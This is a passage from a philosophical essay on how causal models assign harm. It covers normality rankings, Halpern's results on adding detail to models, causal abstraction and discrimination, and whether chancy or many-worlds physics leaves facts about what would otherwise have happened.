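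Ranking situations by how normal they are can also explain why, in Northcott's example, you killed the plants by forgetting to water them and the Queen did not. In a similar case from Halpern and Hitchcock, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. In their ranking, it would have been more normal than what happened for the assigned doctor to treat the patient, and less normal for any other doctor to step in. Only the assigned doctor's omission therefore counts as a cause. The model gets this right because Halpern and Hitchcock included the duty roster in the ranking.

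Grading also makes distant causes weaker. In another example, a match ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, its insurer loses a fortune, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. The match led to his death only because of several unusual conditions: rum nearby, other flammable material near the rum, a particular insurer and an unstable executive. The insurer's loss needed only the last of these to lead to his death, so it has a more normal witness and is the better cause.

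### Part of the concept, or a mistake?

Halpern and Hitchcock anticipate the objection that their account makes causation subjective and dependent on values. They accept this for actual causation, but hold that the structure described by the equations is objective. Their *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) calls the causal model "the objective core of causation". In *Pearl on Actual Causation* (2021), Hitchcock suggests that actual causation may, like justice, be partly subjective and impossible to define precisely. On this view, singling out some causes is useful because it directs attention to what someone should correct. For example, the department can solve its problem by stopping professors from taking pens.

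Others regard the effect of norms as a bias that comes from wanting to blame someone. Güver and Kneer (2023), in *Causation and the silly norm effect*, found that people also give more causal weight to someone who breaks an irrelevant or silly rule. Differences in how far the person could foresee the harm did not explain this. The result is hard to explain if norms work by making people imagine the rule being followed. If Professor Smith had broken only a rule about wearing hats, people who imagined him following it would still imagine him taking the pen.

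But a desire to blame the rule-breaker should raise his rating whether or not someone else's act would have been enough. In Icard and colleagues' experiments, his rating fell when either act was enough. People also have no reason to blame a wire. A third possibility is that participants take "caused the problem" to mean "is responsible for the problem", which would explain judgments about the professor better than those about the wire. Several processes may affect these judgments. Icard and colleagues found a smaller effect in a story with a good outcome, and suggest that people may be reluctant to credit wrongdoers with good results.

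The dispute matters in court because judges often decline to explain "cause" to juries, leaving them to apply its ordinary meaning. Legal training may not remove such effects. In *Not as Bad as Painted*, Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues revisit earlier findings that legal experts judge an act more intentional when its side effects are very bad than when they are only somewhat bad. Those findings are weak evidence about how lawyers judge causes because they concern intention.

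An AI system should correct for the effect if it is a bias, but not if norms are part of the concept. In that case, a system that ignored norms would be using a different concept, one on which the assistant caused the problem as much as the professor did.

### What better physics would leave open

A system that learns from human language probably picks up some of these norms, even if its designers don't intend it to. *Learning from explanations* reports that people who know how a situation works can infer how normal a cause was when they hear someone cite it. For example, "The fire started because there was oxygen" suggests a place where oxygen is unusual, such as a laboratory chamber that normally has none. Text full of such remarks contains information about what its writers considered normal, mixed with information about which events depend on which.

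A system would need the department's rules, not more physical detail, to distinguish the professor from the assistant. If it learned that professors had permission after all, its verdict would change because of a new fact, and its concept of harm could stay the same. Moral norms are a harder case. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people with opposing views on abortion and euthanasia also gave opposing answers about what the people who performed them had caused. Their disagreement about causes follows their disagreement about values, and two systems with the same understanding of physics could inherit it.

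Statistical norms can change without anyone revising a moral view. Suppose the child on the side street has an asthma attack that depends on the long red light, the weather and the parents' decision to rent there. In the first week of the new timings, people would probably blame the light. After ten years, the long red might seem normal, and people would be more likely to mention the weather or the parents, even though the child was breathing just as much exhaust.

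## Does adding detail to a causal model change who caused the harm?

Two people can agree on the norms and the physics and still disagree about who did the harm, because they describe the events with different variables. The standard example is a story by the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown. If the bottle was someone's heirloom, then on the causal account, whoever caused it to shatter harmed its owner. Most people say that was Suzy, not Billy.

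A simple model has three variables: $ST$ is 1 if Suzy throws, $BT$ is 1 if Billy throws, and $BS$ is 1 if the bottle shatters.

$$BS = \max(ST, BT)$$

The equation has the same form as the one for lightning and the match, so Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition counts both throws as causes. This model cannot distinguish between the two children, and its equation also fits a different story in which both rocks hit at the same instant and both children broke the bottle.

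Halpern therefore adds a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle ($SH$) and one for whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact ($BH$):

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \times (1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH)$$

If you remove Suzy's throw, the outcome still depends on Billy's. But the definition's requirement that ruled out the antidote in the unpoisoned coffee also applies here. Billy's throw must shatter the bottle even if you hold the steps in between at their actual values. If you remove Suzy's throw and hold $BH$ at its actual value of 0, the bottle survives. Billy is therefore no longer a cause, but Suzy still is. A stable concept allows this change because a new fact explains it, namely that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't.

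### A better magnifying glass

Adding variables can produce any verdict if the modeler may also change what the model already contained. Suppose someone adds a new path from Billy's throw to the bottle, so that the bottle shatters even if neither rock hits it. Billy becomes a cause again, but only because the new path changed the story being modeled.

To exclude such cases, Halpern defines a *conservative extension*. The new model keeps every old variable and may add others. However you set all but one of the old variables, the remaining one must take the same value in both models. He compares this to looking at the same scene through a better magnifying glass. The five-variable model is a conservative extension of the three-variable model. For example, if only Billy throws, $SH = 0$ and $BH = 1$, so the bottle shatters, as it does in the three-variable model.

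This condition rules out less when the first model is simpler. It rules out adding the extra path for Billy to the five-variable model, because in that model the bottle survives if neither rock hits. But it allows the same path if you start from the three-variable model, which has no variables for hits and so contains nothing that the path would contradict.

### Flipping without end

Halpern proves that under the 2005 definition, the answer to "did $A$ cause $B$?" can alternate between no and yes forever as conservative detail accumulates.

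His construction starts with two events that both happen, $A = 1$ and $B = 1$, where neither affects the other. $A$ is not a cause of $B$. Now add a variable $X_1$, whose actual value is 1, and let

$$B = \max(A, X_1)$$

As long as $X_1$ keeps its actual value, $B$ happens with or without $A$, so nothing in the old model has changed. But if you set $X_1$ to 0, $B$ happens only if $A$ does, so $A$ is now a cause of $B$.

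Next add $Y_1$, which copies $X_1$, and let $B$ happen except in two situations:

- $A = 0$ and both $X_1$ and $Y_1$ are 0.
- $A = 1$ and $X_1$ differs from $Y_1$.

While $Y_1$ copies $X_1$, they never differ, so $B$ behaves as it did before. To make $B$ depend on $A$, you again set $X_1$ to 0, and $Y_1$ follows. But with $A$ at 1, the definition also requires $B$ to happen if you return $Y_1$ to its actual value of 1. $X_1$ and $Y_1$ then differ and $B$ does not happen, so $A$ is no longer a cause. Setting $Y_1$ to 0 directly doesn't help, because you can then return $X_1$ to 1 and get the same mismatch. Adding $X_2$ makes $A$ a cause again, adding $Y_2$ undoes that, and so on.

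The causal verdict can flip in the same way in the rock-throwing story, which looks less contrived than these equations. The model in each row below is a conservative extension of the one in the row above.

| What the model adds | Is Billy's throw a cause? |
|---|---|
| Billy's throw and the bottle, with Suzy's throw in the background | No |
| Whether Suzy throws | Yes |
| Whose rock hits the bottle | No |
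| Whether a catcher is standing by the bottle | Yes |
| Whether Billy's throw distracts the catcher | No |

There was no catcher, but if there had been one, he would have stopped Suzy's rock unless Billy's throw distracted him. With this imagined catcher, the bottle shatters only if Billy throws. That remains true when $BH$ is held at 0, because Suzy's rock does the damage, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. In the last row, you can also hold fixed that Billy distracted nobody, and the dependence disappears. Imagining a second catcher would start the process again. An agent could learn only true things about the scene and still change its mind each time about whether Billy's throw was a cause.

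Halpern finds the theorem disconcerting but doesn't think it causes trouble in practice. A child may first believe that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, and learn later that the rock has to hit it. After that, Halpern thinks, few new features should matter except in very abnormal circumstances, because we would probably have noticed them already if they mattered in ordinary ones.

### Ruling out the imaginary catcher

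His remedy uses the normality ordering. He assumes that if a newly added variable departs from the value its equation gives it, the resulting situation is not at least as normal as what actually happened. A situation with a catcher then cannot serve as a witness, so Billy's throw is still not a cause.

Halpern proves that, in general, a single event that was not a cause cannot become one through conservative extension under this assumption. A cause may still become a non-cause, as Billy's throw did when the model included hits, but it cannot then become a cause again.

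Combinations of events are slightly less stable than single events. In one example, two scanners record a vote, and the record in one of them counts as a cause of the candidate's victory. The two records together do not count, because a cause may not contain unnecessary parts. Adding a variable to the model shows that the single record was not a cause, which makes the pair a cause. Adding another variable shows that the pair was not a cause either. However, a combination that stops being a cause cannot become one again when more variables are added, so its status cannot keep changing forever.

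The assumption is strong, as Halpern acknowledges. It amounts to treating whatever a new variable actually did as normal for that variable, which is reasonable for a missing catcher but not for lightning. Suppose a model contains only an arsonist's match and a forest fire, with a simultaneous lightning strike in the background. The forest would have burned anyway, so the match is not a cause. If you add lightning as a variable, the 2005 definition correctly counts the match as a cause, because without the lightning the fire depends on the match. Under the assumption, however, a forest without lightning can't be at least as normal as one with it, so the arsonist's match still doesn't count as a cause.

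Investigations of harm often turn up variables with abnormal values, such as a gas leak that nobody smelled. A system with a much better model than ours should find more such variables. Halpern argues that we would have noticed important variables sooner, but his argument is about what people notice, so it is less reassuring when applied to such a system.

### The definition behind the formal account of harm

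Beckers and colleagues' formal definition of harm uses a stricter test from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which lets you freeze other variables at their actual values but not change them. Suzy's throw passes this test in the five-variable model because the bottle survives if you remove her throw and freeze $BH$ at 0. In the three-variable model, the two throws pass only together. Halpern calls each throw *part of a cause* and thinks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts in this sense.

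Halpern's *Actual Causality* devotes a section to stability. Under the modified definition, the verdict on a single event can change only once as a model is conservatively extended, from not a cause to a cause. If an event is a cause in the old model, removing it while holding certain variables at their actual values changes the outcome. A conservative extension keeps the old variables, their actual values and the relations among them, so the same test still changes the outcome and the event remains a cause. This requires no assumption about normality. An event that was not a cause can become one because each new variable is another that can be held fixed.

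The formal account of harm follows the same pattern. As long as the default utility and the person's utilities stay the same, adding conservative detail can raise the measured amount of harm but never lower it. The added detail can therefore show that an action was harmful, but an action that the definition already counts as harmful will still count as harmful. This improves the result for Batman, whose heart attack counts as a harm once the model includes a variable for whether the cannonball killed him. But the definition also wrongly counts the officer's staying on the bank as a harm, even though he couldn't have saved the drowning soldier, and further detail about the sharpshooters won't change that. Correcting the error would require finding a mistake in the original equations or amending the definition.

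Halpern's normality assumption does not easily solve this problem. His proof still works for the modified definition, but the assumption removes the result that the extra variables were added to get. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, you imagine that only Billy throws and that his rock still doesn't hit the bottle. This violates the equation for $BH$, so the assumption excludes it. Suzy's throw is then no longer a cause by itself, and the two throws together are the cause again, as in the three-variable model.

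Whether an event is part of a cause is also less stable than whether it is a cause by itself. If you ask whether Billy's throw is *part* of a cause, the modified definition gives the same series of answers as the table above. For example, when the model includes a possible catcher, Billy's throw and the catcher's absence together form a cause. This matters for joint harms. Under the modified definition, neither of two simultaneous bullets is a cause by itself, so any verdict on one gunman depends on whether his bullet is part of a cause.

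### Can a theory ignore the choice of model?

Some philosophers look for a theory of causation in which what caused what doesn't depend on the model. In *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation*, Gallow (2017) distinguishes default states from deviant ones. For a neuron, resting is the default and firing is deviant. On his approach, removing an inessential variable from a model should never change whether one event caused another.

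The restriction to "inessential" variables matters, because no theory could give the same verdicts whatever variables are added or removed. The three-variable model fits both the story in which Suzy's rock hits first and the story in which both rocks hit together, but Billy helped break the bottle only in the second. A theory that gets both right must therefore use information that the model leaves out. At best, we can find out which variables are safe to remove. We also need a basis for choosing the default states. Physiology may provide one for a neuron, but not for deciding whether watering a friend's plants is the default for someone who promised to do it.

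Replacing one variable with another can also change who appears to have caused a harm, even if the model still contains the same information. In an example of Hall's that Halpern adapts, Alice finds out which party Betty supports and David finds out which party Edward supports. Both report support for the Democrats, and a clerk records it. Suppose Betty's boss then fires her because of the record. In a model with one variable for each report, only Alice's report contributed to the firing. A second model replaces the variable for Alice's report with one for whether the two reports agree. You can still work out Alice's report from David's report and whether they agree. But in this model, changing David's report while holding the agreement fixed changes Betty's record, so David appears to have helped get her fired.

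Hall calls this result "plainly silly". Halpern replies that it would be right in another story, in which an interviewer learned only that Betty and Edward had the same preference and the clerk inferred Betty's from Edward's. The two models differ on what would stay the same if David had reported something else. In the original story, Alice's report would have stayed the same and the agreement would have disappeared, so the first model fits that story better. A system that learns its own variables may well learn ones like "agreement", and it will then assign harm to the wrong people unless it also learns which of its variables can change separately.

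### Leaving detail out

Any agent that acts in a city also has to simplify. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, explain when this is safe with the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model lists shades such as crimson, scarlet and cyan, and a coarse one lists only red and blue. An *alignment*, $\tau$, translates the detailed values into coarse ones. The coarse model is a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one if it makes no difference whether you intervene first and then translate, or translate first and then intervene:

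$$\tau\big(\text{detailed result of } \mu\big) = \text{coarse result of } \nu$$

This must hold for every detailed intervention $\mu$ that amounts to the coarse intervention $\nu$. Painting an object crimson and painting it scarlet both amount to making it red. If the bird pecked only at crimson, "make it red" would have no single effect and the abstraction would fail. A queue-length variable in the traffic system would fail in the same way if diesel engines brought on the child's asthma attacks and electric cars didn't.

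An exact abstraction of a causal model preserves the effects of interventions but may change who counts as a cause. The three-variable model of the rocks is an exact abstraction of the five-variable one, since every combination of throws has the same effect on the bottle in both, but Billy is a cause in only one of them. An AI system could therefore predict correctly whether the bottle breaks for every combination of throws and still be wrong about which child broke it.

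*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring a simplified explanation, using ten simulated systems that each had a valid explanation and deliberately broken alternatives. Only causal scores reliably distinguished good explanations from bad ones, and only if they also tested *faithfulness*, which means intervening on the variables that the explanation leaves out to check that they have no influence. The three-variable model fails this stricter test, because making Suzy's rock miss saves the bottle when Billy hasn't thrown. A model of a single child throwing a single rock would also fail if it left out whether the rock hit, even though its verdict would be correct, so the test finds omitted steps but doesn't show which of them matter for blame.

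*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) presents a method that guarantees that causes found in the coarse model are also causes in the detailed one. The method looks for the causes of failures in noisy machines, where a cause is defined as something that makes the failure more probable than it would otherwise have been. A program groups detailed states into coarse ones. Since the states in a group may have different probabilities, the program accepts a suspected cause only if the lowest probability of failure through that cause is higher than the highest probability of failure without it. If no suspected cause passes this test, the program splits one of the groups and tries again.

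In one example, a car tries to climb out of a valley and sometimes fails. One coarse state gave a probability of failure of at least 0.10, compared with up to 0.15 without it, so it did not count as a cause. That state combined three detailed states. After the program split them, one state, in which the car was accelerating forward but barely moving, did count as a cause, because the corresponding figures were 0.345 and 0.15.

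With this method, the program can therefore treat a coarse "yes" as final but should check a coarse "no" in more detail. That is a sensible rule for a system that must say who did harm before it has examined everything. But the guarantee covers only detail already in the program's full model, so a variable that nobody had thought of, such as whose rock hit, could still change the verdict. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, add that researchers have not agreed on which of several related notions of abstraction suits each situation.

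### What counts as changing only one thing?

All these tests assume that people can tell which real action corresponds to which intervention in the model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) opens with a dialogue that shows why this is harder than it seems. Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, so changing $B$ should not change $A$. Omar does something that changes $B$, and $A$ changes too. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on $A$ as well. If she accepts an action as an intervention on $B$ only when the result fits her model, no experiment can prove the model wrong.

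Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule for matching actions to interventions is circular in this way if it meets four conditions that each look desirable. They also analyse five rules that avoid the circularity by giving up at least one of those conditions. The traffic-light operators could use Sofia's defence. If engineers shorten the long red light and the child's attacks stop, the operators can say the engineers also changed which lorries use the avenue, so the experiment did not test the light alone. To settle whether the light harmed the child, both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as changing only the light.

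The same problem arises with discrimination, a concept that is moral as well as causal. In an experiment that Mossé and colleagues discuss, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Critics dispute the seemingly natural conclusion that race caused the difference. They argue that race is partly made up of social facts about names, schools and neighbourhoods, so nobody can change an applicant's race while holding all of those facts fixed.

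Mossé and colleagues answer that race is a high-level variable, as red is in the bird example. You change it by changing some of the things that make it up, and the alignment specifies which ones. Suppose an employer marks down graduates of Howard University, a historically Black university, and treats applicants alike in every other way. If the alignment counts education as part of race, changing an applicant's race can include changing the university, and race caused the worse treatment. If the alignment treats education as separate, you hold the university fixed when you change race, and the effect disappears. Mossé and colleagues want people to state the alignment openly, so that others can challenge it on empirical or moral grounds. They don't claim that their framework chooses it.

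"Worse off" works in much the same way. For the child on the side street, it might cover her lung function, her sleep, the school days she misses and her fear of another attack. A detailed model could show how the red light affects each, and that some groupings are unusable, for instance if two kinds of breathlessness respond to the light in opposite ways. But suppose the new timings leave her lungs as they were and make her afraid to play outside. Someone still has to decide whether that fear belongs in the alignment before the model can show whether the light made her worse off.

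## Is there a fact about what would have happened otherwise?

Even if everyone agreed on what "worse off" covers for the child with asthma, applying the counterfactual comparative account would still require knowing how she would have fared under different timings. The account assumes there is a fact about this, but there may not be one if the laws of physics are chancy.

### A ball that hangs in the air

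Suppose you are holding a ball and never let go. It seems obviously true that if you had let go, the ball would have fallen. On the standard theory of such sentences, this is true only if the ball falls in *every* nearest possible world where you let go. These worlds match ours until shortly before you open your hand, and obey our laws of physics afterwards.

Peet and Pitcovski explain why this causes trouble. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the laws give only a probability for each place a particle might go next. When you let go of a ball, it will almost certainly fall, but there is a minute probability that its particles will move so that it hangs in the air. A world where that happens shares our past and breaks no law, so it is among the nearest. It is therefore false that the ball would have fallen if you had let go. It is also false that it would *not* have fallen, since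 it falls in almost all of the nearest worlds.

Now take someone who dies at twenty. In three of the nearest worlds where she survives, the rest of her life adds 2, 4 or 6. In a fourth, a quantum fluctuation damages the pain centre of her brain and leaves her in agony for good, which adds −10. On the comparative account, the harm $H$ of her death could then be any of these:

$$H \in \{2,\; 4,\; 6,\; -10\}$$

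It is therefore indeterminate whether her death is a harm of 6 or a benefit of 10. Some freak event could make almost any alternative far better or far worse, so hardly any event is determinately harmful or beneficial to anyone.

Peet and Pitcovski accept indeterminacy in some cases. In another of their examples, Ruth is driving through the woods and plans to toss a coin at the next junction. One road probably leads to treasure and the other to a gang that would enslave her, but she dies before she gets there. It seems reasonable to think that nothing settles whether her death was bad for her, but it is much less reasonable to think the same about every murder victim.

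Physics might turn out not to be chancy, since some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as Bohmian mechanics, are deterministic. Peet and Pitcovski think the problem would remain, because a world with chancy laws is at least possible, and genocides there would surely harm their victims. The problem is more practical for an AI system. If it switched from a deterministic physics to a chancy one and stopped counting murder as harmful, it would fail the requirement that verdicts on clear cases stay the same.

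### Ignoring the freak worlds

The obvious response is to find a reason to exclude the world where the ball hangs in the air. Some philosophers hold that exactly one world is nearest, and that nothing explains why it is that one. Since the ball falls in almost all the candidate worlds, it almost certainly falls in the nearest one. Peet and Pitcovski reply that a high probability of being right is not knowledge, so on this view nobody could know that any famine or genocide harmed its victims.

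Other philosophers lower the standard and count "the ball would have fallen" as true if it falls in most of the nearest worlds, or if its chance of falling, given that you let go, is high. Still others, following David Lewis, change what counts as near, so that a remarkable and improbable event makes a world more distant. How typical an event is matters here, as well as how improbable it is. Ten thousand heads in a row is exactly as probable as any other particular sequence of ten thousand coin tosses, but far less typical than a sequence with about half heads.

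All these approaches restore, or almost certainly restore, the verdict that dying at twenty is harmful. Peet and Pitcovski argue that the approaches go wrong when a freak event really happens. In their example, Buster has a life not worth living, and nothing suggests that it will improve. He jumps from a cliff, but a passer-by grabs him. Jeff Bezos stops to see what is happening, and an extremely improbable quantum fluctuation in his brain makes him give Buster ten billion dollars. Buster goes on to live very well.

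The rescue clearly benefited Buster. To work out whether his death would have harmed him if the rescue had failed, you go to the nearest worlds where he dies and consider what would have happened there if someone had saved him. The fluctuation in Bezos's brain is left out as another freak event, so Buster would have gone back to a life not worth living, and his death would have benefited him. The repaired accounts therefore imply that being saved was good for him and that not being saved would have been good for him too. Peet and Pitcovski call this the *asymmetry problem*.

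They admit that intuitions about Buster may vary, so they add a case with numbers, which we can imagine as a botched treatment. A patient's life is heading for a total value of −100, and a course of treatment would raise it to 150. A mistake stops the treatment. Then a freak event that could not have happened without the mistake adds 300, and the patient ends up at 200. The mistake has benefited the patient by

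$$200 - 150 = 50$$

If nobody had made the mistake, the patient would have been at 150. Measured from there, the mistake would have led to −100, because the freak event again drops out. So the *absence* of the mistake would have been a benefit of

$$150 - (-100) = 250$$

Avoiding the mistake would thus have been five times as beneficial as making it, although the patient is better off with the mistake.

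Milder freak events do happen. In December 2020 South Africa's national lottery drew the numbers 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and twenty people held winning tickets. If Buster had bought one of those tickets after his rescue and won just enough to make his life worth living, the same puzzle would arise without any quantum effects on a billionaire.

The asymmetry is a reason not to use these measures to choose between options, because a system told to pick whichever act "would be more beneficial" could pick the one that leaves the patient worse off. It is less clear that the asymmetry refutes the comparative account. The figure of 50 comes from a world where the freak event happened, and the figure of 250 from worlds where it didn't, so it isn't surprising that they differ. Someone who wants to know which outcome is better for the patient can compare 200 with 150 and ignore the 50 and the 250.

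Another option is to accept the indeterminacy and let truth come in degrees. If someone would have been better off in 50 of the 100 nearest worlds without an event, "the event harmed her" is true to degree 0.5. For dying at twenty, the degree would be very close to 1. But Buster's case is still a problem, because "it was good that he was saved" and "it would have been good if he hadn't been" are both true to a high degree. Deciding how to act is also a problem. One theory of decisions under indeterminacy says you should pick one of the candidate worlds at random, treat it as the nearest, and act accordingly. Very occasionally, you would then be right to act as if torturing someone to death did not harm them.

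Peet and Pitcovski conclude that giving up the comparative account is the least bad option, though they know of no other account that explains why death is a harm. Pitcovski's later account, which is based on explanation, may still work if physics is chancy, since an explanation doesn't have to make its result certain. But if a death can explain why someone had no old age only when they would otherwise have had one, his account needs the same missing fact about what would have happened.

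### Most ordinary harms

The philosopher Alan Hájek thinks most ordinary statements about what would have happened are false, and he has an argument that doesn't rely on quantum mechanics. Such statements leave details open, but they seem to imply more specific statements that fill those details in. As *Unspecific antecedents* explains, "If Bob had wine, his medication would cause a severe reaction" seems to imply that he would have a reaction to red wine in particular. By the same reasoning, "If the arsonist hadn't lit the match, the cabin would be standing" seems to imply that it would be standing if he had used a flamethrower instead. Since that is false, the original statement would be false too. The standard theory rejects the inference from the general statement to the specific one, because worlds where the arsonist uses a flamethrower are usually less similar to ours than worlds where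 he goes home.

Adam Wingårdh objects that in most standard cases of harm, there is no true answer either way about whether the victim would have been better off otherwise. In the abstract published by LSE, he calls this more decisive than objections like Batman's heart attack, which show only that the comparative account gets some special cases wrong. All counterfactual accounts require that a harmed person would have been better off otherwise. If this isn't true of most victims, then on those accounts it isn't true that most victims were harmed. His objection also covers accounts based on how the victim would have fared without some state the event caused, such as a wound.

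The cabin example shows how ordinary such gaps could be. If the cabin had stayed standing, its owner might have had twenty good summers there, or might have fallen through a rotten step in the first week. The nearest worlds can differ in how her whole life goes, even if nothing as strange as a hanging ball happens in them.

A defender could compare something narrower than whole lives. Whether the owner's life would have gone better is open, but she would have had a cabin in nearly all the nearest worlds, and a man whose leg the loan shark broke would have had a sound leg that evening. These narrower claims are much closer to determinate, but they support only the verdict that someone was harmed in one respect, and the defender still has to account for the few worlds in which the cabin collapses that night or the leg breaks anyway. Eggleston argues that there are definite facts about which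 acts harm people, but he claims only that these facts are secure in many cases, or at least that Norcross's arguments about context don't make them less secure, and chance is a separate threat to them.

### Comparing chances instead of lives

If there is no single alternative life to compare with, we can average over all the possible ones. Let $\mathbb{E}[W \mid \neg e]$ be the average value of the person's life without the event $e$, weighted by the chance of each outcome. Suppose the freak future has a chance of one in a billion, and the futures that add 2, 4 and 6 share the rest equally. Dying at twenty is then a harm of almost exactly 4. The comparison no longer requires every future to give the same result, and the freak one hardly affects the average.

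There are two ways to use this average. One compares it with how the person's life actually went, and the other with how it could have been expected to go given the event:

$$H_1(e) = \mathbb{E}[W \mid \neg e] - W(@) \qquad\qquad H_2(e) = \mathbb{E}[W \mid \neg e] - \mathbb{E}[W \mid e]$$

$H_1$ doesn't solve the asymmetry problem. Buster's actual life is far better than death, so his rescue was a benefit, but his chances at the cliff were poor, so his death would have been a benefit too. $H_2$ solves the problem because the chances just before an event are the same whether or not it then happens. If an event is a harm of 50, its absence would have been a benefit of 50.

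Another case from Peet and Pitcovski shows what $H_2$ gives up. Alfi has to reach New York within ten hours or face punishment. The flight takes two hours and the drive takes fifteen. He catches the flight, which crashes and kills him. In one version, the laws of nature are chancy and a freak quantum event brings the plane down. In the other, the laws are deterministic and the pilot is so drunk that a crash is inevitable.

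| Event | $H_1$: outcome against chances | $H_2$: chances against chances |
|---|---|---|
| A passer-by saves Buster | Benefit | Harm |
| Alfi catches the flight; freak crash | Harm | Benefit |
| Alfi catches the flight; drunk pilot | Harm | Harm |

Under $H_2$, the passer-by harmed Buster, who went on to have a wonderful life, and Alfi benefited from catching the flight that killed him. These verdicts are reasonable as judgments about which option was the better bet, but they fit poorly with what most people mean when they ask whether someone came to harm.

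Peet and Pitcovski object that a theory should not treat the two crashes differently, and $H_2$ does. One could use Alfi's own estimate of the risk instead of the physical chances, since he knew nothing about the pilot. Boarding would then be a benefit in both versions. But the verdict would depend on whose estimate one used, and an AI system that knew about the pilot would disagree with Alfi. Stability requires only that some fact explain this disagreement, and a fact about the pilot does.

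$H_2$ also leaves out harm to particular patients. *The Application Matters* (2026) describes a reading of "first, do no harm" on which killing a patient who would have lived counts for more than saving one who would have died. Applying that rule requires knowing, or at least estimating, how many patients are of each kind. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, likewise defines a treatment's harm as the probability that it makes an individual's outcome worse. He divides this into direct harm and harm through an intermediate step, and derives a range for each.

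Such a range may reflect a limit on what researchers know, since a trial reveals only one of each patient's two outcomes. But if physical chance decides whether an untreated patient recovers, a treated patient may have no second outcome to discover. The range would then be wide partly because there is no fact to find, and better instruments could not narrow it. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) sets out a way to choose treatments without these paired outcomes, which Mueller and Pearl's approach relies on. A doctor using the 2023 approach could still choose the treatment with the best expected result, but could not give extra weight to patients the treatment made worse off.

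### When every outcome happens

In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed what is now called the *many-worlds* interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this view, the quantum state of the universe separates into *branches* that stop affecting one another, and every possible outcome of a measurement occurs on some branch. If a quantum device determines whether you win a prize, then afterwards some people who remember being you will have the prize and others won't.

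Each branch has a *weight*. If the quantum state is a sum of outcomes with coefficients $c_i$, the weight of outcome $i$ is $|c_i|^2$, and the weights add up to 1. Physicists usually treat these numbers, called Born weights, as probabilities. But if every outcome is certain to occur, it isn't obvious what a weight of 0.9 could be the probability of.

David Deutsch, and later David Wallace, tried to answer this with decision theory. Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, summarises their conclusion. From a few supposedly natural axioms, it follows that a rational believer in many worlds must act to maximise

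$$\sum_i |c_i|^2\, U_i$$

where $U_i$ is the utility of what happens on branch $i$. The weights then do everything for a decision that probabilities do in a single world.

In outline, the argument begins with two branches of equal weight and a prize on one of them. Moving the prize to the other branch changes nothing you care about, so you should give the two branches equal importance. Now suppose the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and an irrelevant quantum event splits the heavier branch into two branches of 1/3 each. Two of the three equal branches came from the heavier one, so it should have had twice the importance of the lighter one.

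This works only if the extra split doesn't matter in itself, an assumption Wallace calls *branching indifference*. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) argues against two of his reasons for it. The first is that microscopic events split the world constantly, so nobody could take the splitting into account in practice. The paper argues that an agent might be able to change the rate of splitting, for instance by producing entropy faster, and that the probabilities don't depend on what an agent can do in practice. The second reason, which the paper presents as central to Wallace's case, is that branches have no definite number, so their number can't matter.

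Hilary Greaves instead takes the weights to measure how much you should care about each of your future selves, so the theory doesn't have to say that you are uncertain about anything. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, thinks this makes clear that, on every version of the view, a decision in many worlds affects the welfare of a whole group. He argues that agents may then have reasonable preferences about how good and bad outcomes are spread across the group, and that no axiom of rationality can forbid these preferences.

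### What "better off" would compare

Many worlds partly solves the problem of the hanging ball. Once you specify how the young woman's death is avoided, the laws determine the whole set of branches that follows. Lives that add 2, 4, 6 and −10 would all have occurred, with definite weights. Kent would dispute this, because he thinks Wallace's theory defines neither the branches nor their weights precisely. Even if it does, there is still no fact about which of those lives would have been *hers*, because the people living them would all have had an equal claim to be her.

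This leaves the same two averages as before, with weights in place of chances. $H_1$ compares the life she had on this branch with the average across the branches where she survives, while $H_2$ compares one whole set of branches with the other. A doctor who wants to count the patients a treatment makes worse off needs a third comparison, between each branch on which a treated patient dies and the branch that *this* patient would have been on without treatment. The weights don't provide that comparison, because they give only the share of branches on which patients recover under each option, much as a randomised trial gives the share of patients who recover. A match between individual branches exists only where something from before the treatment, such as an allergy, already determines the outcome.

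### Certain harm to someone

Suppose a slightly better painkiller carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a quantum event determines whether a patient dies. If there is only one world, a doctor who prescribes it to one patient will almost certainly harm nobody. On the many-worlds view, the doctor can be sure that someone who remembers being this patient will die on branches with a total weight of one in a million. Any one observer should expect to see the same things on either view, but other people's experiences matter ethically whether or not the doctor ever observes them.

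Philosophers and physicists have written far more about whether the many-worlds interpretation can make sense of probability than about what it implies for harm, and some of the most direct discussions of harm are essays and blog posts. One of them, *The Physics of Harm* (2025), treats a 20 per cent chance of death as 0.20 real deaths among a person's future branches. But many risks reflect ignorance about something already settled. If one patient in five is fatally allergic to a drug, a doctor who doesn't know whether a particular patient is allergic might put the risk at 20 per cent, but the drug will kill that patient on nearly all the branches that follow or on hardly any. A weight of 0.20 also isn't a number of deaths, because it doesn't specify how many branches there are.

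Counting branches would also cause a problem because branching seems to produce many more minds tomorrow than exist today, a concern raised in *Ethics in Many Worlds*. If each of those minds counted fully, a headache tomorrow would be much worse than the same headache today, and it would be kinder to hurt someone now than later. Weighting the branches avoids this because the weights still add up to 1 after any amount of branching.

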